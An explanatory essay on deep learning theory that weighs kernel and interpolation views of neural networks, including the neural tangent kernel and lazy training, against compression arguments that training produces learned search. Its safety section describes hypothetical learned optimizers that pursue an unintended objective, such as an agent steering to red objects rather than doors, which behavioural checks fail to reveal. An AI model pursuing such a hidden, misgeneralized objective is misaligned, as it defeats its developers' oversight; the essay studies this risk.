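# Kernel and interpolation views of deep networks as a reply to compression arguments for learned algorithms

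## Kernel predictors, interpolation and learned algorithms

Theorists disagree about what a deep neural network has learned once it is trained. According to the compression argument, a network trained on enough varied tasks will learn a general procedure, perhaps one that searches through possible answers, because a procedure is shorter to write down than a table of answers and training favours short descriptions. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a version of this view. According to the kernel reply, a trained network is a smooth predictor that compares a new input with the training examples and blends their answers, so nothing pushes it towards short programs. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) makes the related claim that networks interpolate strongly inside their training domain and do not extrapolate at all.

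### Networks, training and test data

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the example of a network whose input is a picture 28 pixels square, represented as a list of 784 numbers, and whose output is the probability that the picture shows a cat. The network computes this output in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and then applies a simple nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

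The weights start out random. Training needs a set of examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, and a loss L(θ), a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step. It computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

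θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step, and training repeats the step many times. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can read off every weight and every gradient in this process. But the process is so complex that knowing all these numbers is not enough to understand what kind of computation they produce together.

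Low loss on the training data is weak evidence of learning, since a network with enough weights can store the answers. Researchers therefore measure the error on test examples held back from training. Good test results show that the network generalizes, at least to new inputs from the same source. It is harder to generalize out of distribution, which means answering correctly on kinds of inputs that training did not cover, such as larger numbers, longer texts or unfamiliar surroundings.

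### A kernel predictor with two training points

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel predictor, or kernel machine, scores a new input x against every training input and adds up the scores, with a weight aᵢ on each example:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

Training determines the coefficients aᵢ but does not change the kernel. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) interprets the formula as comparing a new input directly with the training examples.

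Two training points are enough to show how this works. Let the inputs be 0 and 1 and the answers also 0 and 1, so that the obvious rule is y = x. Take the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which equals 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The similarity between the inputs 0 and 1 is exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. For the predictor to return the right answer at both points, the weights must satisfy

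a₁ + 0.61a₂ = 0
0.61a₁ + a₂ = 1

which gives a₁ ≈ −0.96 and a₂ ≈ 1.58. With n examples there are n such equations. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, write the general solution as a = K⁻¹y, where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs and y is the list of answers.

| Input x | Rule y = x | Gaussian kernel | Linear kernel |
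|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | practically 0 | 10 |

Halfway between the training points, the Gaussian prediction is close to the rule's value. The input 0.5 has similarity 0.88 to each point, so the prediction is 0.88 × (1.58 − 0.96), or about 0.55. At x = 10, both similarities are nearly 0, so the prediction is also nearly 0, while the rule gives 10.

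The last column comes from the same formula with the linear kernel, K(x, x′) = xx′. Every input has similarity 0 to the training point at 0, so that point drops out. A weight of 1 on the other point fits the data and gives f(x) = x, which is right at 10 and at ten million. Kernel predictors can therefore be accurate far from their training data. They fail where their fixed measure of similarity does not match the rule, which can happen even at the training points. If we add a third training point, (2, 4), no choice of weights lets the linear kernel fit all three, because it can only produce straight lines through the origin. The Gaussian kernel can fit them all.

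The output of a real network need not fade to zero either. A ReLU network's function is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and past the last crease it continues in a straight line. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* lists this as one way a network's output far from the data can be arbitrary, since the last piece need not have the same slope as the rule. For example, *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) cites earlier work in which networks that learned to add real numbers fitted their training range accurately without recovering the exact rule.

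This toy example bears on deep learning because very wide networks, under suitable conditions, train exactly as kernel predictors do. Their architecture determines the kernel, which is called the neural tangent kernel. Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, explains this result and warns that it cannot account for deep learning's practical success.

### Interpolation and the smoothest fit

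Both predictors in the table interpolate, meaning they fit every training example exactly and fill in between them. The simplest interpolating method is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the closest training example.

Statisticians long distrusted exact fits because real data contain errors, and they expected a curve that passes through every error to predict badly. Belkin, Ma and Mandal tested this on six real datasets and two artificial ones. Their kernel predictors fitted the training data exactly or nearly exactly and still did well on test data, even with many of the labels replaced by random ones. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) reports that with one common kernel, the test error stayed very near the best achievable when noise had corrupted as much as 80% of the data. Calling a network an interpolator therefore does not imply that it performs badly on familiar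 kinds of input.

But many predictors can fit the same data exactly, just as infinitely many curves pass through any two points. Each kernel has its own measure of roughness, the kernel norm, and the kernel predictor is the exact fit with the smallest norm. Belkin regards this as a very pure form of Occam's razor, the maxim that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best, with "simplest" read as "smoothest". What counts as smooth depends on the kernel. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) describes a family of kernels that, in the limit and for inputs on a line, joins neighbouring training points with straight segments.

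### Tables, procedures and search

The compression argument uses "simplest" in a different sense. It measures a function's simplicity by its description length, which is the length of the shortest program or code that specifies it. Neither smoothness nor a short description implies the other.

Counting change shows the difference. The task is to find the smallest number of US coins (pennies, nickels, dimes and quarters) that add up to a given number of cents. Twenty-four cents takes six coins, 25 cents takes one, and 26 takes two.

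A lookup table solves the task for amounts up to 99 cents by storing 99 answers. It has no entry for ten dollars.

A similarity-based predictor does badly even inside the range. The Gaussian kernel above, fitted to the answers for 24 and 26 cents, predicts about 4.3 for 25 cents. The neighbours' answers do not indicate the sudden drop, and amounts such as 50 and 75, where the same drop occurs, are too far away to affect the prediction.

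A procedure instead takes as many quarters as fit into the amount, then as many dimes as fit into the remainder, then nickels, then pennies, and counts the coins. It uses no earlier examples, and it correctly returns 40 for ten dollars.

In Python the procedure takes fewer than fifty characters. The table for amounts up to 99 cents is 99 digits long, so the saving is modest, but a table that reaches ten thousand dollars needs a million entries while the procedure stays the same. A kernel predictor written out as a formula also grows with the data, because it includes every training example and a weight for each, though sometimes the sum simplifies to something short, as it did with the linear kernel. This difference in length makes the compression argument attractive, but the argument depends on the premise that training selects for short descriptions. If training selects for smoothness instead,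 the coin function is a hard case, because its graph is jagged even though its code fits on one line.

The similarity-based predictor would succeed with a better kernel. Suppose the kernel compares two amounts by how many quarters, dimes, nickels and pennies the procedure pays out for each. The answer is then the sum of four numbers, and a linear kernel learns it from four examples (1, 5, 10 and 25 cents). But whoever designed that kernel has already done the coin-counting. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) contains a somewhat similar result. It proves that infinitely wide networks, in the regime where they act as kernel predictors, can learn to carry out binary addition and multiplication from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. The proof trains them on templates for the single steps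 of each operation rather than on ordinary problem-answer pairs. The result therefore refutes any claim that kernel predictors cannot execute algorithms, but it leaves open whether they would find the steps unaided.

A learned algorithm is a multi-step procedure that training has encoded in a network's weights and that computes the answer from the structure of the problem. Every network carries out some computation when it runs, but that alone does not qualify as a learned algorithm. It can be hard to tell from a network's outputs whether it has learned one because, as *Deep learning as program synthesis* observes, a memorized table and a general method can compute the same function on a finite set of inputs. The difference lies in the mechanism. The essay also concedes, against its own position, that weights vary continuously and that a smooth path from a network that stores answers to one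 that computes them has no obvious point where the mechanism changes.

Learned search is a special case of a learned algorithm: the procedure generates candidate answers, evaluates them and selects one. For 25 cents, a searching program would list all 13 ways of making up the sum, count the coins in each and keep the smallest count. The quarters-first procedure reaches the same answer without comparing any alternatives. Plenty of tasks have a shortcut of this sort. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, mention tic-tac-toe, which simple rules play perfectly, so that training has no need to produce a search. (Their own use of "learned algorithm" is wider and takes in any model that training finds.)

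### Why the difference matters for safety

A search needs a score to rank its candidates. Engineers who write a search program also write its score, but when training produces the search, it produces the score too, and selects it only for leading to good results on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to reach the doors of mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects.

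The coin example works the same way. Training on amounts up to 29 cents could produce a search that ranks combinations by weight, lightest first, when the designers wanted the fewest coins. Up to 29 cents, the lightest combination always has the fewest coins too, so no training example would correct the mistake. At 30 cents, the search picks three dimes (6.8 grams) over a quarter and a nickel (10.7 grams), because it is correctly minimizing weight, an objective that nobody specified.

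A similarity-based predictor has no such component. Its formula contains training examples, weights and a kernel, but no list of candidates and no score to rank them by. It can still do harm by being wrong about something important or by faithfully reproducing bad examples. But it lacks the part that would keep steering competently towards the wrong result in situations that training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

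They are more confident that behaviour alone is not enough to show whether a system searches. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search; its designer did the searching. This matters in practice because, as *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues, current alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, which affect behaviour through the internal structures that form in the model. A developer who has checked only that the outputs are right on familiar inputs does not yet know which structure the data produced.

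## The compression argument for learned algorithms

The standard version of the compression argument comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who were asking when training would produce a model that itself searches. It has two premises and a conclusion. (A policy is a rule for turning inputs into outputs.)

1. Training favours policies with a low description length.
2. When tasks vary enough, the shortest policy that does well on them is a general procedure.
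3. Training on varied tasks therefore tends to find a general procedure.

The compression argument's conclusion covers general procedures of any kind. Concluding that networks learn search in particular also requires assuming that, for some tasks, the shortest good procedure is a search.

### Pressure towards short descriptions

Hubinger and colleagues expect almost every training method to have some bias towards simplicity. Engineers often build one in, by penalizing large weights or by making parts of a network share the same weights. Networks also tend to fit simple functions to their training data without such a penalty. And a network has limited capacity, so a policy that uses more than it needs leaves less for improving performance elsewhere.

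John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, adds a counting argument in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). A policy that needs few weights leaves the others free to take any value, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to land on one of them. If each weight had only two possible values, a policy that fixes 10 weights would be implemented by one in 1,024 of all settings, and a policy that fixes 20 by about one in a million.

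The same halving appears in Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It averages the predictions of every program that could have produced the data, and a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. When the code is a program, description length is called Kolmogorov complexity, written K. No computer can calculate K in general, so Solomonoff induction serves as a standard for judging real methods.

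### Why the shortest policy might be a search

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second premise with a maze. The task is to read a maze and output a path through it, and training uses only one maze. A policy can store the route turn by turn, or it can work out a path through whatever maze it receives. If the maze is long and complicated enough, the stored route takes more space to describe than the path-finding program. Roughly, a route with 10,000 left-or-right turns takes 10,000 bits, while a path-finding program takes a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits. With only 100 turns, the stored route would be shorter. A training method that selects for short programs might therefore produce a policy that solves every maze after training on a single long one.

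As with the coin table, variety strengthens the case for a learned algorithm, because each new maze lengthens the stored list but not the algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues give Go, chess and shogi as examples. These games have an enormous number of positions, but a tree search guided by heuristics (rules of thumb) plays well in all of them. Compression does not help a classifier trained on random noise, because there is no general rule to find.

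### A toy model of varied tasks

Hubinger and colleagues also make a separate argument from variety, which they put into a small formula. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training can do this work in advance, or the trained model can do it at run time, when it knows which task it faces. The formula gives the best split:

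x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x]

- N is the number of task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the total optimization that training supplies, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization that the model does at run time on the instance in front of it.
- f(x) is what training has to spend to build a model capable of x.
- (P − f(x))/N is what remains for tuning the model in advance, shared equally among the instances.

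"Argmax" means the value of x that makes the whole sum largest. The run-time term x is not divided by N because the model solves only one instance at a time.

The formula doesn't specify f. Suppose f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search takes more of the budget than the last, and let the budget P be 10,000. Raising x then helps until x reaches N/2, or until x reaches 100 and the search has used the whole budget.

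| Instances (N) | Best x | Cost of building the search | Advance tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With two instances, training can tune the model for both, and search adds almost nothing. With 200, the whole training budget goes into building the search (x = 100), and the model does all its instance-specific work at run time. Above 200 instances, x stays at 100, while tuning alone becomes less and less useful. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. Plants' built-in responses had to be simple because evolution was tuning them for so many situations, while animals with nervous systems can work out some of their responses on the spot.

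The model's most doubtful assumption is that every instance needs a completely different policy. In practice, tuning for one language or one kind of puzzle helps with the next, so the effective N is smaller than the number of instances. Search may also need many bits before it helps at all, since half a search algorithm may be useless. If building any search takes an extra 5,000 bits, it is no longer worth building at N = 100, though it still is at N = 200.

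The formula does not include description length, so the toy model could hold even if premise 1 fails. But the model does assume that training finds the best split. Hubinger and colleagues warn that gradient descent, because it moves in small steps, can miss a good algorithm if the partial versions along the way perform badly.

### Networks that read whole datasets

Storing answers looks least promising when each input is itself a dataset. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that reads a training set together with a new input and returns probabilities for the new input's label. Its weights stay the same from one dataset to the next. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) explains the method. Developers choose a prior, a probability distribution over the hidden facts that could lie behind a dataset. They draw some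 hidden facts from the prior, use them to generate a dataset D, and hold back one example (x, y). The network's loss is

−log q(y | x, D)

where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The lowest average loss belongs to the Bayesian answer, called the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well it explains D.

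As a simple example, suppose each dataset comes from tossing a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the Bayesian probability of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12, or about 0.67. This formula is a general procedure that handles every sequence without any search. A table covering every sequence of 100 tosses would need about 10³⁰ entries. Developers also generate new synthetic data for each batch, as *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so the network has almost no chance to reuse a stored answer.

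Most problems have no such formula. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of calculating the probability of rain given that the grass is wet. An exact answer requires adding up every combination of alternative explanations, such as snow or a sprinkler, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" in which one network generates hypotheses about the world and a second, trained on synthetic data from those hypotheses, answers questions. This is called amortized inference, because most of the computation happens once, in training, and each later answer requires little more. The proposal also allows the system to use extra computation at run time to generate explanations and arguments before it answers. Engineers add that deliberation on purpose, whereas learned search would arise in the weights without anyone designing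 it.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out the general mathematics. Let training draw each task ν with probability w(ν), and let the network predict the next symbol in a sequence from that task. The predictor with the lowest average loss is then the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

in which ν(x) is the probability that task ν produces the sequence x. If the weights w(ν) are proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), the mixture is Solomonoff induction. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes an attempt to approach this ideal by training networks on the output of universal Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can run any program.

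This result gives premise 1 less support than it seems to. The bias toward short programs comes from the data, because the designers of the training made simple tasks more common. The derivation doesn't imply that gradient descent favors short programs, or that the trained network's weights encode one.

The result also describes a perfect predictor, and Li and Teng show that a nearly perfect one can fail badly in rare environments. They take the ideal predictor and make it guess at random after an opening sequence that is rare in training. If the opening has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 random guesses in a row raise the average loss over training tasks by at most 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, the predictor makes all 10,000 random guesses. Excellent average performance is therefore weak evidence that a network has found a fully general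 procedure. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that any good predictor will exploit statistical regularities, so predictive success is compatible with Solomonoff-like induction but does not establish it.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, from January 2026, extends the argument to deep learning as a whole. Program synthesis is the search for a program that fits some data, and Furman hypothesizes that deep learning is a tractable form of it. Gradient descent would then find the kind of simple program that Solomonoff induction favours, with little enough computation to run on real computers.

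Furman defines a program as a composition of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs, such as a logic gate that takes two or three bits. Without this limit, a lookup table would count as a program, because a single piece could depend on the entire input. The hypothesis concerns what training adds to the network's wiring. Furman compares this wiring to a chip with a generic grid of components, which an engineer then configures into a particular circuit.

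Part of Furman's case rests on the curse of dimensionality. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε, a broad class of methods that includes neural networks needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures how smooth the function is. With an error of 0.1 and r = 2, ten inputs require about 100,000 parameters, and the 784 inputs of a small picture require about 10³⁹². Real networks classify such pictures with far fewer parameters, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman proposes that this structure is compositional. Any function with a logic circuit of manageable size also has a neural network of manageable size. Some functions built up in many successive steps can be represented compactly by a deep network but require exponentially many neurons in a shallow one.

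The argument shows that these functions are not arbitrary, but Furman concedes that their special structure could be something other than composition. A function that depends on only a few combinations of its inputs would also escape the curse of dimensionality. The theorems also concern only what a network can represent, so they don't establish what the network will learn in training.

Furman also points out that the same training procedure lets a network memorize random labels and generalize from real ones. On his hypothesis, a short program underlies real data but not random labels. Kernel predictors can also do both, so this observation does not favour an explanation based on programs over one based on smoothness.

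He acknowledges that much remains unproved. Researchers have found algorithms inside some networks, most clearly in small ones trained on modular addition, but he says this does not show that networks always learn them or that training is consistently biased towards simplicity. Nobody has yet defined precisely what a program is in a space of continuous weights. It is also unclear how gradient descent could favour short programs when the loss measures errors and has no term for program length.

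### The cost of running a search

Even if training does favour simplicity, a short program can be very inefficient. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, gives the example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. Human programmers like short code because it saves them time. In gradient descent, the network's size fixes how many steps it can take and how much it can store, and training favours the weights that perform best within those limits. Search uses computation that the network could have used for a better direct policy, so Vendrov expects training to produce something more like a collection of heuristics. He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where no shortcut works as well as search.

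Wentworth replied that this objection assumes a crude search that generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead looks for a gap in the calendar first, because time is scarce, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. The general method is to ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls turns the shortest path into a straight line, and straight-line distance to the exit then suggests where to explore first. A system that can generate heuristics this way does not have to store a separate set for each goal.

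He adds that search is recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same routine can find both. A compact network would therefore benefit from having one reusable search routine that accepts many goals.

In a comment on the reply, Vendrov called general-purpose heuristics a strong argument and said he now thought learned search considerably more likely. But he thought the point about recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their own results back into themselves, and not to transformers. This objection is weaker for a transformer that writes out intermediate steps and then reads them back. Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would make learned search more likely.

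Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what "search" means. For Vendrov, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Wentworth counts a process as search if it takes in a wide range of goals and returns good plans for them, even if it evaluates very few candidates. His reply is therefore better evidence for flexible problem-solving than for search in Vendrov's narrower sense.

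### The premise in dispute

Vendrov still disputed premise 1. He holds that gradient descent finds functions with a low norm, a measure of size, and that a low norm is not the same as a short description. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had some mathematics suggesting that the two might be roughly equivalent, and Vendrov agreed that this would be a crux for him.

An experiment by Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, gives some reason to doubt the premise. They wrote description length into the loss directly:

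total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data, given the model

They proved that transformers have objectives of this type whose minimum approaches the best possible compression, up to a constant, as the models grow. They then built a simple solution to an algorithmic task by hand and confirmed that their objective favored it. But standard optimizers, starting from random weights, failed to find such a solution. The experiment covers only one task, and a better optimizer might succeed, but it shows that training can miss a short program even when the loss rewards shortness. Ordinary training includes no such reward.

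Hubinger and colleagues themselves treat the premise as uncertain. They point out that a tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, will never become an optimizer, however varied its tasks. A training method that looked for the shortest source code would be much more likely to produce one. They say it is less clear how strongly realistic training methods favour learned search, since that depends on the biases of the method and the architecture. The kernel reply is that these biases favour functions with a small kernel norm rather than functions with a short description.

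## How lazy training turns a network into a kernel predictor

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that very wide networks with suitably scaled weights train as kernel predictors. The kernel reply depends on this result. The proof starts from an equation that holds for networks of any width.

### The neural tangent kernel

Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors on the training examples:

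L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Suppose also that gradient descent takes extremely small steps, so that the weights move smoothly. Theorists call this idealization gradient flow. The weights then move with velocity

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

- t is training time. The learning rate only sets the speed, so it drops out.
- f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the current error on example i.
- ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output at xᵢ. It is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the output at xᵢ rises as that weight rises.

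Now take any input x, whether or not it was in the training data. Its output changes only because the weights change. By the chain rule, the rate of change is the sum, over all weights, of the output's sensitivity to the weight times the weight's velocity. In symbols, df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the velocity gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

This K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products, so it is large when the same changes to the weights move both outputs in the same direction. If the output at xᵢ is too low, training raises it, and the same adjustment raises the output at every x that is similar to xᵢ under the kernel.

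At each moment, then, the network's output on an input changes by a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples. K measures these similarities using gradients that depend on the current weights, so it changes as the weights move. Adding up the changing kernel over training gives the path kernel, the basis of a broader claim about all networks. But the network is a kernel predictor in the ordinary sense only if K keeps its initial value.

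*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) gives the exact condition: the kernel is constant if and only if the output is a linear function of the weights. Real networks are not linear in their weights, but any smooth function looks linear from close enough. Near the starting weights θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Training is lazy when this approximation stays accurate until training ends. The approximate network is linear in θ but not in x, since the gradient can depend nonlinearly on x. So a lazy network can still learn curved functions.

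### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is f(x) = uvx, with two weights u and v and one training example, input 1 with answer 1. The gradient of the output is (vx, ux), so the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (u² + v²)xx′

and at x = x′ = 1 it equals u² + v². Any weights with uv = 1 fit the example. Which ones training reaches depends on where it starts:

| | Start at u = 10, v = 0 | Start at u = v = 0.1 |
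|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 before training | 0 | 0.01 |
| Final weights | u ≈ 10.0005, v ≈ 0.1 | u = v = 1 |
| Kernel before training | 100 | 0.02 |
| Kernel after training | about 100.02 | 2 |
| Time until the output reaches 0.99 | 0.046 | 4.6 |

A conserved quantity explains the difference. Under gradient flow, u changes at the rate (1 − uv)v and v at the rate (1 − uv)u. So u² changes at the rate 2uv(1 − uv), and v² changes at exactly the same rate. Their difference, c = u² − v², never changes. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4(uv)², the kernel is

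u² + v² = √(c² + 4(uv)²)

Training moves the output uv to 1. If it starts from u = 10 and v = 0, c = u² − v² is 100, and the kernel u² + v² grows only from 100 to about 100.02. If it starts from u = v = 0.1, c is 0, so the kernel is always twice the output and both grow a hundredfold.

The linear approximation is accurate at u = 10, v = 0 but fails at u = v = 0.1. In the first case, it predicts that raising v by 0.1 will fit the example, and training does almost exactly that. In the second, the slopes are so small that fitting the example under the approximation requires raising both weights to 5.05, where the real network would output 25.5.

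Because this network takes a single number as input, its kernel can change in size but not in shape, and both runs end with the same function, f(x) = x. With two input numbers, the results differ. Let f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, and train on one example, the input (2, 1) with answer 2. One rule that fits is "copy the first number". If both u's start at 10 and both v's at 0, training is lazy and finds approximately 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂. If all four weights start at 0.1, it finds about 0.95x₁ + 0.10x₂, which is close to copying the first number. In this second run, the network learns which feature of the input to use, as its kernel goes from weighting the two inputs equally to giving the first about ten times the weight of the second.

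*Get rich quick* (2024) exactly solves a minimal model that transitions between lazy training and feature learning. It finds that rapid feature learning in linear networks requires balanced layers that learn at similar speeds, as with u = v here, but that in nonlinear networks an imbalance that makes the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning.

### The trained network as a formula

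When the kernel is fixed, the equation for the outputs has an exact solution. Let f₀ be the untrained network's function, X the training inputs and y, as before, their answers. K(X, X) is the table of similarities used earlier, and K(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and each training input. The training errors then obey a linear equation,

d(f(X) − y)/dt = −K(X, X)(f(X) − y)

and they shrink to zero as long as K(X, X) has an inverse. The fully trained network is

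f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The trained network's output is its initial output plus a kernel predictor fitted to the initial errors. At each training input, this correction cancels the initial error exactly, so the network interpolates the training data.

Some patterns of error disappear faster than others. In the earlier example of a Gaussian kernel and two training points with similarity 0.61, the average of the two errors decays at the rate 1 + 0.61 = 1.61, while their difference decays at 1 − 0.61 = 0.39, about a quarter as fast. For a network 10,000 neurons wide and 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three highest rates were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The fastest pattern was almost constant across the images, so such a network would correct the overall level of its output about 40 times faster than anything that distinguishes one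 digit from another. Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a reason to stop training early, since the slow patterns are typically noisier.

If f₀ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y, the smallest-norm exact fit described earlier. Training finds this fit because every update adds multiples of the training examples' gradients to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction that would leave all the training outputs unchanged. Any other set of weights that fits the data also includes movement in such a direction, at right angles to the rest, and therefore lies further from the start. The kernel norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight movement that produces it in the linear approximation, so the nearest weights that fit the data give the exact fit with the smallest norm.

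In the example with the input (2, 1), the initial kernel treats both numbers equally, so the norm depends on the sum of the squared coefficients. The sum is 0.8 for 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ and 1 for copying the first number. Lazy training picks the blend because its norm is smaller, although the copying rule is shorter to state.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe the same preference in ordinary linear regression. Gradient descent from zero favours features that are large on the data, because they need only small coefficients. If the features are the Legendre polynomials in their usual form, gradient descent fits the data mainly with low-degree polynomials and uses high-degree ones sparingly to fit the remainder.

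Real networks do not start at zero, so the change f − f₀ from the initial function f₀ has the smallest norm, rather than f itself. An experimenter can remove the initial function by subtracting it from the output, or by building the network from pairs of identical hidden neurons whose output weights have opposite signs, so that each pair cancels at the start.

### Wide networks before training

The initial function f₀ is random because the initial weights are random. In a wide network its output at any input is a sum of small contributions from a great many neurons, and by the central limit theorem such a sum follows a bell curve. The outputs at several inputs together follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property at every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process. Its mean, which is zero here, and its covariance

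Σ(x, x′) = the average of f₀(x)f₀(x′) over random initial weights

determine it completely.

Σ is also a kernel, but it isn't the NTK. Jacot and colleagues calculate both layer by layer. If K and Σ̇ are known up to some depth, adding a layer gives

K(new) = K(old) × Σ̇ + Σ(new)

where Σ̇ is the average product of the nonlinearity's slopes at the two inputs. The term Σ(new) comes from training the last layer, and K(old) × Σ̇ comes from training the layers below it. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the initial weights. The training answers play no part in deciding which inputs count as similar.

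Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, over many random starts, the outputs of infinitely wide networks remain Gaussian throughout training. At the end of training, their mean is K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y, and the remaining spread comes from f₀ and vanishes at the training inputs. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the outputs closely followed the formulas throughout training.

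The result can be read as Bayesian inference with the Gaussian process as the prior if training adjusts only the last layer, because then the NTK equals Σ. When training adjusts every layer, the distribution of trained networks is in general not the Bayesian posterior of any probabilistic model. So ordinary training does not compute the Bayesian answer for the network's own prior, even where the kernel account holds exactly.

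### Why width freezes the kernel

A single hidden layer is enough to see why K stops changing. Let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ sⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

with m hidden neurons. Each sⱼ is a fixed sign, +1 or −1, and training adjusts only the vectors wⱼ. The gradient with respect to wⱼ is sⱼx/√m if neuron j is active (its input wⱼ · x is positive) and zero otherwise. The kernel is therefore

K(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (fraction of neurons active at both inputs)

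With random initial weights, this fraction approaches a fixed value as m grows, just as the fraction of heads does over many coin tosses. Sutherland derives the limit, (π − φ)/2π, where φ is the angle between the inputs. For inputs of length 1, the kernel is 1/2 when they are identical, 1/6 when they are 60 degrees apart and 0 when they are at a right angle.

Training can change this kernel only by switching neurons on or off at the training inputs or at x, and in a wide network too few switch to change it much. Suppose the output has to move by about 1. Each of the m neurons contributes its change divided by √m, so if all of them move the output in the right direction, each needs to change by only about 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons, that is about 0.01, compared with initial values of about 1. Only neurons already within about 0.01 of zero can switch.

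*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) turns this reasoning into a short proof for networks that train only their biases, the constants added to each neuron's input. Over a fixed training time, at most on the order of √m neurons switch at any training input, where m is the network's width. If the network is made 100 times wider, the bound on the number of switches grows tenfold, but the bounds on the fraction of neurons that switch and on the change in the kernel both fall to a tenth.

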